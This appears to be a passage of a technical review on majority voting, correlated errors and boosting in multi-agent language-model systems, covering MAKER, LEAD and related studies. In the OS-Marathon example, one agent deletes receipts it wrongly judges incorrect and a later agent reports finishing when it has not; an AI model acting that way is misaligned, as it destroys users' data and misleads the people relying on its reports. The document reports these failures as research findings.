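The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Single models had failed on much shorter versions. Meyerson and colleagues cite earlier tests in which leading models usually solved puzzles with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell rapidly to zero with more disks. Cognizant (2025), in its announcement of the MAKER result, says they failed completely at about eight disks, or 255 moves. The tests used models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, and later ones may get further. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse when models had to list the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, which ruled out a memorised solution. The results fitted an error model in which small random errors accumulate, and voting can repair such errors.

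The strategy in each agent's prompt was a complete procedure for choosing a move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk where it was.

Before the full run, the researchers measured the error rates of several models on a random sample of steps. The procedure determines the right move at every step, so they could score the answers automatically. Small models that answer without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced reasoning models, and error rates stayed stable as the number of disks increased. Among the commercial models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the cheapest tokens, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost for the whole task. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, looked even cheaper, but the researchers did not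 use it because its hosting service was less reliable.

The formula gave k = 3 for a 95% chance of success. That lead is enough only if the error rate per step is below about 0.36%. At the 1% error rate in the worked example above, the run would probably have failed.

MAKER also discards suspicious answers before they count as votes, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. The program rejected every answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one very long answer, the model misread the top of a peg early on and then reasoned in circles until it ran out of tokens. If a share v of the answers survives, discarding the rest multiplies the cost by 1/v, a small increase when few answers are bad. The format rule also rejected any new position in which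 the 20 disks did not each appear exactly once, so it partly checked correctness.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needed at least three answers per step, or more than three million calls in total. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The simpler rule of accepting the first answer to collect three votes would also have given the right move every time.

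One successful run cannot show that the system succeeds 95% of the time, because a system that fails half its runs would produce the same result half the time. The votes on individual steps are better evidence, because there were more than a million of them and they mostly matched the theory's predictions.

The evidence that errors do not recur on the same steps is more limited. In a preliminary test, gpt-4.1-mini answered 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step failed both times. This rules out a strong tendency to repeat errors but not a weak one. If the model made 20 errors in the first run and each had a one-in-ten chance of recurring, there would still be about a 12% chance that none recurred. A random sample is also likely to miss rare steps that the model usually gets wrong, and a single such step could ruin the full run. If there were one among the 1,048,575 steps, a sample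 of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including it.

Errors did cluster in the full run. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when the researchers accepted overlong answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers removed some of the excess, which mattered more than the small effect on average accuracy.

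Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The smallest disk had just moved, and the right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. Two rival answers moved disk 13 instead. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the agents behind these answers read one list backwards and mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk. Their answers passed the filter because they had the right format and contained all 20 disks. The agents agreed on the wrong move but wrote the new position in two different ways, so their votes were counted separately. If they had written it the same way, those votes would have been combined against the right answer. The right answer pulled ahead in further samples, so the vote was not simply lucky. Meyerson and colleagues still treat the step as a warning, and suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one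 unlucky wording cannot mislead every agent.

### What the run leaves untested

The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the run tested only execution, which a short computer program could also have done. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they chose the puzzle to study how reliability changes with length, a purpose it suits well. But other tasks often lack the features that make the puzzle convenient: a few lists of numbers describe the whole situation, every step is about equally hard, and each step has a known right answer, so the designer can measure p in advance and choose k accordingly.

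Two correct answers are also identical, so a program can count votes by comparing text. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers are equivalent in tasks where correct answers can differ. That model would make its own errors, which the formulas do not include.

The same paper includes a small test in which agents did divide the work themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and combine the results. Others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated the process on each part to a fixed depth. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every five-digit by five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones, well above what it managed alone. This is a useful first result, but long multiplication has a familiar method and one right answer, so the test is weak evidence about problems that nobody yet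 knows how to divide.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER within a general theory of how errors spread through networks of agents, in which verifying each part separately can keep errors near zero however long the chain. According to the paper, MAKER matches the theory in structure but not in mechanism, because the paper's proofs concern deterministic certification and MAKER relies on repeated random samples. The theory supports the general design but does not provide a second proof of MAKER's success rate.

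### Steps on which most votes are wrong

The most direct criticism comes from *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), which tested single-step subtasks on the Towers of Hanoi and a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps n red and n blue pieces on a row of 2n + 1 cells by sliding them or jumping over pieces of the other colour. This takes (n+1)² − 1 moves, or 143 moves for n = 11 and 195 for n = 13. The prompt again supplied a winning strategy. The method had lasted for a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi, but in Checkers Jumping, using the model o4-mini and voting with a lead of 3, it succeeded in 76% of 50 attempts at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13.

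o4-mini's errors were distributed differently across steps in the two puzzles. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most about 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but from n = 12 onwards it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes on such a step and a single wrong answer gets the rest, the right answer's chance of winning under the formula is 23% with a lead of 3 and under 2% with a lead of 10, compared with 40% if one agent is asked once. No later agent corrects the mistake, so one such step is enough to make the whole task fail.

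The errors occurred because o4-mini often left out a piece when it wrote out a long row of identical red ones. Disks in the Towers of Hanoi have their own numbers, which makes them easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers or the cells might remove many of the errors, but they leave this for later work. If they are right, p depends on the task, the model and how the designer writes the position down.

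Their test also left out MAKER's step of discarding suspicious answers. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that this step would help against errors a model makes confidently and consistently. Their concern is reasonable in general, but the main error they found produces a board with the wrong number of pieces. A program that counted the pieces, as MAKER's program checked for all 20 disks, would reject it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on votes alone, but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole. Some consistent errors would still get through, such as the wrong answers at step 10,241, which contained every disk.

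Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy, a system called LEAD, gives agents slightly larger subtasks. If all the first answers to a step agree, LEAD accepts that answer. If they disagree, it has agents produce sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, then votes on the current move alone until one answer leads by 3. A move that is hard to get right in isolation can be easier as the second move of a sequence. LEAD solved all the puzzles at n = 11, 56% at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13. When the researchers stopped it from combining sequences with different starting points, it solved 4% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. Varying a step's context seems to matter more than collecting more votes in the same context, which fits Meyerson and colleagues' suggestion about rewording prompts.

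At n = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt, or about 36,000 per move, compared with 1.5 million per attempt for simple voting. LEAD can fail when all the first answers are wrong in the same way. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that the researchers increased the number of first answers from 17 to 70.

### Subtask size and side effects in office work

Checkers Jumping is still a puzzle with a known solution. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studied a more ordinary task, working out value-added tax on sales between countries. The task has five parts, from classifying the goods to deciding whether the seller or the buyer must account for the tax. Santos kept the model, tools and instructions the same and changed only how many agents shared the parts. Over 40 invented cases with five runs each, a single agent got 72% right,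 five agents with one part each got 77%, and the two arrangements in between both got 83%.

The single agent tended to go wrong first in deciding which country's rules applied. With five agents, errors more often appeared in the last part, which depends on all the others. This suggests that a finer division can make individual parts easier but combining them harder. The advantage of the middle arrangements over the finest one did not reach the threshold Santos had set in advance, so the pilot is only weak evidence that the smallest subtasks may not be best. Santos also planted a false record in the correct format to test the effect of a bad handover. Accuracy fell in all the arrangements, and fell most in the finely divided ones.

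Dividing a task without adding votes or checks can lower performance. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a set of long, repetitive tasks for agents that operate a computer, includes a test in which a coordinating program gave each repetition to an agent as a separate subtask. This division by itself made performance worse. In one run, the first four subtasks succeeded, but the fifth agent deleted receipts that it wrongly believed were incorrect, looked for replacements in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth agent started from the damaged state, misread its instruction and reported that it had finished.

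MAKER's vote would be harder to use with agents that operate a computer, because they change it as they work. In the Towers of Hanoi, three agents can each propose a move before anyone moves a disk, so the wrong proposals have no effect. A system could similarly collect votes on each click before carrying it out, but three agents could each attempt a whole subtask only if each had its own copy of the computer or the system could undo the losing agents' changes.

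## How shared errors limit voting, and how common they are in language models

Extra votes resolved the disputed steps in the Towers of Hanoi but could not help on the few steps in Checkers Jumping where most agents made the same mistake. How much voting helps therefore depends on how strongly the agents' errors coincide and on whether a majority ever makes the same mistake.

### What correlation does to an average

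Score the answers of n agents 1 or 0, as in the definition of ρ. If every agent is right with probability p, each score has variance σ² = p(1−p), and each pair of scores has covariance ρσ². To get the variance of the average, add up the n variances and the n(n−1) covariances and divide by n²:

Var(average) = σ²·(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n

For independent agents this is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ρ is positive, it never falls below ρσ². The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much. Setting σ²/n_eff equal to the formula above gives

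n_eff = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

The effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, however many agents vote. In Aksu's example, with ρ = 0.1, the share of correct votes among a thousand agents varies about as much as it would among ten independent ones. If each agent is right 80% of the time, that share typically differs from 80% by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 if the thousand agents were independent.

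A weak correlation also matters in small committees whose members rarely fail. If three agents each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority of them fails 0.03% of the time, which is the figure reliability amplification relied on. At ρ = 0.1, any two of them fail together 0.11% of the time, so a majority fails between 0.11% and 0.33% of the time, depending on how often all three fail together. At ρ = 0.6, a majority fails at least 0.6% of the time, and most of the benefit of voting may be gone.

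### When a shared cause sets a floor

The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, which is not the same as how often the majority is wrong. Aksu's theorem on shared causes, mentioned earlier, gives the error rate itself. Let S stand for everything the agents have in common, such as the question, its wording and their training, and suppose that once S is fixed they err independently. Let p(S) be their accuracy under S. Condorcet's reasoning then applies with p(S) in place of p, so the majority of a large committee is right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. As the committee grows, the majority's error rate therefore tends to

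P(p(S) < ½)

This is the probability that the shared cause pushes the agents' accuracy below one half, and it is a floor that extra voters cannot lower. (The proof excludes the case where p(S) is exactly one half.) The assumption about S is mild, because a theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that it holds for any unlimited population of interchangeable agents.

If the shared cause never pushes accuracy below one half, the floor on the majority's error rate is zero, and correlation only slows convergence. Two invented committees illustrate the difference. Both have an average accuracy of 80% and a ρ of about 0.06, so neither can be worth more than 16 independent agents. Members of the first are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 70% on the rest. Members of the second are right about 82% of the time on 95% of questions, but only about 36% on the remaining 5%. With 11 voters, the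 two majorities are wrong about equally often, on 3.9% and 4.7% of questions. With 101 voters, the first is wrong less than once in 100,000 questions, while the second is still wrong on 5%. A designer cannot tell from average accuracy and ρ which committee they have. To find out, they need to collect repeated answers to the same questions and check whether most answers are wrong on any of them.

In a task divided into steps, S includes the step. Repeated calls to one model can complete a million steps even when the calls are strongly correlated across steps, as long as the right answer is the most common one on every step.

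Suppose instead that the most common answer is wrong on 5% of steps. Adding voters doesn't help on those steps, so even if voting gets every other step right, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A single agent can do better than voting on these bad steps. If an agent is right 99% of the time on ordinary steps and 40% of the time on bad ones, using one agent per step completes the task about 1.8% of the time. For voting to have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, bad steps must be rarer than about one in a thousand. For a million steps, they must be rarer than about one in ten million.

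### How often language models err together

Errors are most correlated among repeated calls to one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this correlation with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models, in teams of 2 to 30 agents. They measured each error in orders of magnitude and split it into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to each answer. The shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in the median model. At that correlation, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question.

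On any one question, the agents' deviations from their model's usual answer were almost uncorrelated, which is consistent with the earlier point that repeated calls with the same prompt are independent draws. But the usual answer was wrong by a different amount on each question, and averaging cannot remove an error that every draw contains. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million, but this pattern explained only about 17% of the shared error.

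The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and answered with their extended reasoning modes switched off, so the figures may not hold for stronger systems. The figures also depend on the questions. On a set of 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, where answers from the same model varied more, averaging reduced one model's error by about 22%.

A similar pattern appears in yes-or-no judgments. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* is based on 174,384 votes collected from 28 models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Each model judged every item once at temperature zero and three times at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output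 is). Votes from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking a majority of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001. The average correlation between openly released models from different families was about 0.6.

These correlations use the hidden-score scale mentioned earlier, on which values are higher than ρ. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37, so even an unlimited number of such agents is worth fewer than three independent ones. The researchers also assume that the shared cause follows a bell curve, which gives the error of an unlimited majority as

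Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r)

where r is the hidden correlation and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p at 80% and r at 0.6, the error falls from 20% to only about 14%. A bell curve always has a tail that pushes the agents below one half, so in this model any positive correlation produces a floor. Whether a real task contains such cases is a question about the task, and a correlation coefficient cannot answer it.

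Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured ρ directly. Three models from different companies judged how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out, using the same search results. Their accuracies were between 81.2% and 82.4%, and the correlations between their errors were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. At those values, three agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 91% if the errors had been independent. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence raised accuracy to 83.4%, one point above the best single model. That difference is only 12 questions, and many questions came from the same markets, so it could easily be chance. The shared search results may account for some of the correlation, since one misleading page could cause all three models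 to make the same error.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest apparent failure of voting. Manrique and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together.

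The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, which averaged about 75%. It lost to the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that were right less than 60% of the time. Manrique and colleagues report that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, which they take to mean that the group as a whole knows the answers. But 15 models guessing at random among the four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Some of the shared errors also came from the questions. Several of the hardest ones depended on a document that the models did not receive or on very recent court rulings, and one contained a mistake.

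### Whether correlation rises with capability

Two 2025 studies found that better models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

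Unlike ρ, this measure captures whether two models that fail on the same questions also give the same wrong answer. Different wrong answers do less harm to a vote because any one of them rarely gets more votes than the right answer.

Kim and colleagues estimated how agreement changes with accuracy. On the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. On the second leaderboard, it rose only from about 40% to 45%, a smaller effect than that of sharing either a developer or an architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, but the size of the effect clearly varies.

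Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance, compared with 50% for two models with 50% accuracy. Goel and colleagues subtract this expected agreement and divide by the most that could remain:

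(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option. By this measure, too, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

Part of the trend could come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, the best models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the benchmark will count this as a shared mistake. As a model's real errors become rarer, such cases make up a larger share of its recorded errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions in their own data as having possible errors in the key. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause there, though this may not hold for other benchmarks.

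The 2026 studies do not show whether the trend has continued. Manrique and colleagues found that the strongest models grouped together regardless of who made them, but they measured how often models chose the same option, including the right one. Strong models would therefore have grouped together even if their errors were independent. Kota tested three models of about equal accuracy, and Fortuna and Bertalanič tested too few large models to identify a trend. The two 2025 studies are good evidence for the models and mostly multiple-choice questions they covered, and it would be reasonable to expect the same of newer models.

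If the trend continues, better agents will still make a team more accurate, because each member will make fewer mistakes. But adding a second or third model will help less than it does now, and designers who use older models to estimate the benefit of voting will overestimate it.

### Which remedies have helped

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested several remedies for shared errors, including the obvious one of using different models. The effects below are all changes in a team's average error.

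| Change | Compared with | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|
| Five different models of similar accuracy | Teams made up of one of those models each | 6.6% lower |
| The same five models | A team of the best of the five | No clear difference |
| A different template for solving the problem for each agent | The same instructions for every agent | 4.6% lower, but not significant after correction for multiple tests |
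| Higher temperature | A temperature of 0.4 | About 1% at most |
| Five agents with two rounds of revision after seeing each other's answers | One agent | 2.1% lower, of which 1.3% came from averaging the first answers |
| A program that multiplies the factors listed by the agents | Agents that estimate the answer themselves | About a quarter higher |

Mixing models helped more than any change of wording or randomness, but model strength mattered more than variety. Of 4,928 possible mixtures of the 15 models, none did significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five, the team's error depended almost entirely on the average accuracy of its members and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. Diversity still has value, since the comparison with single-model teams shows a real gain, but adding a weaker model for variety will often reduce accuracy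 overall, at least when the team gives every member equal weight.

Discussion made agents agree more without making them much more accurate. In the Fermi study, it reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the common error almost unchanged. Agents that revised their answers alone improved about as much as those that discussed them. In Kota's study, one round of discussion lowered accuracy to about 76%, below that of any individual model. Voting without discussion got 117 questions right that the discussing group got wrong, while the group got 37 right that voting got wrong. Kota attributes the loss to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. Discussion also makes votes less independent, so even when it doesn't lower accuracy, unanimity after discussion is weaker evidence than unanimity before it.

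The measured benefit of diversity also depends on the baseline. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) tested systems in which one model reads several candidate answers and writes a final one. On questions that require facts from several documents, the final model scored 9.3 percentage points higher when given candidates from two different models than when given one candidate twice. But it scored only 1 point higher than when given that candidate once, and 3 points lower than when given no candidates. Neither of the last two differences was statistically clear. Most of the apparent gain from diversity in this test therefore arose because repeating a candidate made results worse.

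Another remedy is to leave the correlation between agents in place and change how many approvals the system requires. A simple majority treats both kinds of mistake alike, but accepting a faulty program may do much more harm than rejecting a good one. In the study of 28 models, the researchers estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items, chose the threshold with the lowest predicted loss, and tested it on the other half. The loss was the rate of rejecting good items plus the rate of accepting bad ones, weighted by their relative harm and frequency. It was 60.25 with a simple majority, 52.50 with a threshold chosen as though errors were independent, and 50.77 with a threshold that allowed for correlation. About four-fifths of the improvement came from weighing the harm of each mistake, which a designer can do without measuring any correlations. Allowing for correlation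 added a small but statistically clear improvement, and the two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases.

A system can also examine the reasoning behind votes instead of counting them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* describes a method that splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with the same meaning to form a tree. Wherever the tree branches, an auditing model reads the shared reasoning and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better supported branch. The auditor was trained on examples in which the more popular branch was sometimes wrong. Across four team designs and four sets of questions, auditing was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting.

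The gain came from recoverable cases, in which most agents were wrong but at least one was right. On a set of school mathematics problems, the auditor found the right answer in 65% of these cases, compared with 7% for a model that judged the agents' full answers. The auditor also chose a wrong answer in 2.7% of the cases where the majority was right. Auditing therefore improves accuracy on these problems only if there are at least four recoverable cases for every hundred in which the majority is right. Stronger agents leave fewer recoverable cases, which helps to explain why the gain on these problems was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model but less than one point with the strongest model tested. The auditor cannot find the right answer if every agent makes the same mistake, because the tree then contains no correct branch.

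The auditor may also share the agents' errors. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the test. A program that applies a fixed rule avoids this problem, as MAKER's did when it discarded malformed answers, but it can catch only the errors its rule describes.

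When none of this is enough, a system can use disagreement to decide which questions to pass to a person. Kota ranked the questions by whether the three models agreed and how confident they were. Accepting only unanimous, high-confidence answers would have settled 47% of the questions with 97.9% accuracy. This improves accuracy much more than voting did, but it leaves more than half of the questions to people, and about one accepted answer in fifty is still wrong. All three models made those errors together and with confidence, so their votes can't distinguish the wrong answers from correct ones. According to the study of 28 models, unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than a narrower majority if agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, because the unanimity may result from the shared cause of those errors.

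## Boosting theorems and whether their bounds carry over to agents

Extra votes cannot correct the answer to a question that most of the agents get wrong. Boosting, a family of machine learning methods, targets these questions by training learners in sequence and giving each new one more practice on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. It then combines all the learners in a weighted vote. Boosting theorems show that many barely competent learners can together form a very accurate one, which is close to what the designer of a team of weak agents would like to prove.

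### From weak learners to a strong one

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that does slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that is nearly always right. In their setting, a learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and produces a rule for labelling new ones. A strong learner can, with high probability, reach any error rate above zero if it receives enough examples. A weak learner only has to produce rules with an error rate of at most ½ − γ, where γ is a small fixed edge over guessing. Both must succeed whatever distribution the examples come from.

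Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that any problem with a weak learner also has a strong one. His construction trains three rules. The first learns from ordinary examples. The second learns from a filtered set on which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so it gains nothing by copying the first. The third learns only from examples on which the other two disagree, and the final answer is the majority of the three. If each rule has error β on its own examples, the majority has error

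3β² − 2β³

on the original ones. Three independent machines that each fail with probability β have the same majority error, but Schapire did not assume independence. The filtering makes the overlap between the first two rules' mistakes cancel out of the calculation.

With β at 40%, one round lowers the error only to 35%. But a designer can treat the majority as a single rule and repeat the construction. After six levels, the error is about 0.2%. This takes 729 rules, and the weak learner has to keep its error at or below 40% on every filtered set, including some that look very different from the original examples.

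### AdaBoost step by step

Yoav Freund and Schapire later developed AdaBoost, a simpler method that became the standard one. It starts with N examples labelled +1 or −1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Give every example a weight of 1/N.
2. Train a learner on the weighted examples and add up the weights of those it gets wrong. This total is its weighted error εₜ, and its edge is γₜ = ½ − εₜ. Stop if the edge is not positive.
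3. Give the learner a voting weight of αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ).
4. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by e^αₜ and the weight of each one it got right by e^(−αₜ). Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. To label a new case, let all the learners vote with their voting weights.

Suppose the first learner gets three of ten examples wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its voting weight is 0.42. After rescaling, the three mistakes weigh 1/6 each and the seven correct examples 1/14 each, so each group has half the total weight. The first learner would score 50% on the new weights. To have an edge, the next learner must do better on the examples the first one missed.

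The proof of AdaBoost's bound uses a quantity that is easier to handle than the number of mistakes. Let f(x) be the total voting weight for +1 minus the total for −1. If the vote gets example i wrong, then yᵢf(xᵢ) is zero or negative, and exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) is at least 1. The average of this exponential over all the examples is therefore at least as large as the training error, the share of examples that the vote gets wrong. Each round multiplies the average by

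2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)) = √(1 − 4γₜ²) ≤ exp(−2γₜ²)

so after T rounds in which every learner has an edge of at least γ,

training error ≤ exp(−2γ²T)

With an edge of 0.1, 231 rounds bring the bound below 1%. Training error on N examples is always a multiple of 1/N, so the vote makes no mistakes on them once the bound is below 1/N. For 1,000 examples and the same edge, that takes 346 rounds.

### An edge on every weighting instead of independence

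Hoeffding's inequality gives the same formula for independent voters, with the number of voters in place of the number of rounds. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, derive both bounds and confirm that the constant is identical. The assumptions are quite different, because AdaBoost deliberately trains each learner according to its predecessors' mistakes, which makes the learners dependent. Instead of independence, the theorem needs every learner to have an edge over random guessing on the weighted examples it is given, even when almost all the weight is on the hardest ones.

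Hoeffding's bound applies to each new question while the system is running, because fresh votes can reduce the chance of error on a question nobody has labelled. AdaBoost's bound covers a fixed list of examples whose answers the designer already knows.

Requiring an edge on every weighting is a strong condition. If all the available learners get the same example wrong, none of them has an edge on a weighting that puts everything on that example. By a classical result, a pool of learners keeps an edge of γ on every weighting only if some weighted vote of its members gets every example right, with the right side ahead by at least 2γ as a share of the total vote. Boosting therefore assumes that shared errors set no floor, rather than overcoming such a floor.

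This matters most for designers who use a frozen model, one they do not retrain. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that if no weighted vote of a fixed pool can get its error below ε₀, an edge of γ can last at most ln(1/ε₀)/(2γ²) rounds. They also tested a pool of 30 coding agents on 55 repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems. The pool consisted of two Claude models with three kinds of feedback, and five runs of each combination. There was at least one task that none of the agents solved, so no choice of voting weights can bring this pool's error below 1/55, or about 1.8%. With that minimum error, an edge of 0.1 could last at most 200 rounds. The agents all used one company's models, and a more varied pool might do better.

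Training can help because a new learner can acquire abilities that the earlier ones lacked. A new prompt or tool may also help, as a different starting position often did on Checkers Jumping. The theorem would apply to such changes only if they kept producing an edge on the cases that still failed, which nobody has shown.

### From training error to statistical risk

A low training error is useful only if the vote also does well on new cases. Researchers found that AdaBoost's error on new cases often kept falling even after its training error had reached zero. This was unexpected because the usual bounds on statistical risk get worse as a rule becomes more complicated, and adding hundreds of learners makes the vote more complicated.

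In 1998, Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee offered an explanation based on margins. The margin of an example is the share of the voting weight on the right answer minus the share on the wrong one, so it lies between −1 and 1. A vote of 51% to 49% and a vote of 90% to 10% are both right, but their margins are 0.02 and 0.8. Further rounds tend to widen the narrow margins. The theorem says that for any threshold θ above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ,

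statistical risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin ≤ θ) + O(√((d·ln²(N/d)/θ² + ln(1/δ))/N))

Here d is the VC dimension of the weak rules, the size of the largest set of examples that they can label in every possible way. The number of rounds does not appear. The examples must be drawn independently from the distribution on which the system will work.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that d is usually unknown for a language model that writes code, and that the bound fails if agents can add new tools during the process. A designer with a frozen model can bound d by fixing a list of prompts in advance. A thousand prompts to one deterministic model give a thousand fixed rules, whose VC dimension is at most 10. Even then, with θ at 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound's second term is about 0.92 with 100,000 labelled examples and about 0.14 with ten million. The theorem is good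 evidence about why boosting works, but it seldom gives a number usable in a safety case.

PAC-Bayesian bounds give more useful numbers. The designer chooses prior weights P for the voters before seeing the data and final weights Q afterwards. Let r be the expected error rate of a voter drawn at random according to Q, and let r̂ be its value on the N training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

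r ≤ r̂ + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far the final weights have moved from the prior ones. For 30 agents with equal prior weights and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most about 2.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever final weights the designer chooses.

This bounds the average voter, and a further step is necessary to bound the vote. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the weight is on a wrong answer, so the vote's error is at most 2r. Pascal Germain and colleagues, in a 2015 paper on majority votes, refined this with the rate a at which two randomly drawn voters disagree:

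vote's error ≤ 1 − (1 − 2r)²/(1 − 2a)

for r below one half. A designer can estimate a from unlabelled cases, which are usually much cheaper to collect. For a large committee whose members are right 80% of the time, the bound is 15% if the shared-error correlation ρ is 0.1. At a ρ of 0.5 it rises to 47%, which is worse than the 40% given by 2r.

The measured correlations between language models are mostly too high for the refinement to help. For the three models that judged prediction markets in Kota's study, the bound is about 51%, although their vote was wrong only 17% of the time. For the 30 coding agents, whose average error was 35.6%, the simpler bound is 71.2%, and the majority vote's error was 41.8%. Both bounds hold, but neither shows that voting is better than using one agent.

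A designer who only wants to bound the statistical risk of a finished system can instead test it on fresh cases, which requires no theory of how the parts work together. Long tasks are a problem for both approaches. To have a 99% chance of getting a million steps right, a system needs an error rate of about one in 100 million per step, and confirming that directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 million fresh steps without a mistake.

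### The Agentic Boosting Protocol

The most literal attempt to apply AdaBoost to agents is the Agentic Boosting Protocol, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues published in September 2026. Its examples are specifications, such as a bug report or a failing test, and its learners are agents that propose changes to a program. The protocol raises the weight of specifications that an agent fails, chooses the next agent by its weighted error, and stops if no agent has an edge.

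The paper proves the bound exp(−2γ²T) for the protocol, and the researchers checked the algebra with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. But the proof is the ordinary AdaBoost proof, which concerns a weighted vote on whether each specification has been solved. The protocol as written instead returns a program made by applying the agents' changes one after another. A later change can break what an earlier one repaired, and the bound does not account for this. Even if the system kept every version, a vote showing that most agents had solved a specification would not identify which version to use. The system would also need a test or a way to recognise that two programs do the same thing.

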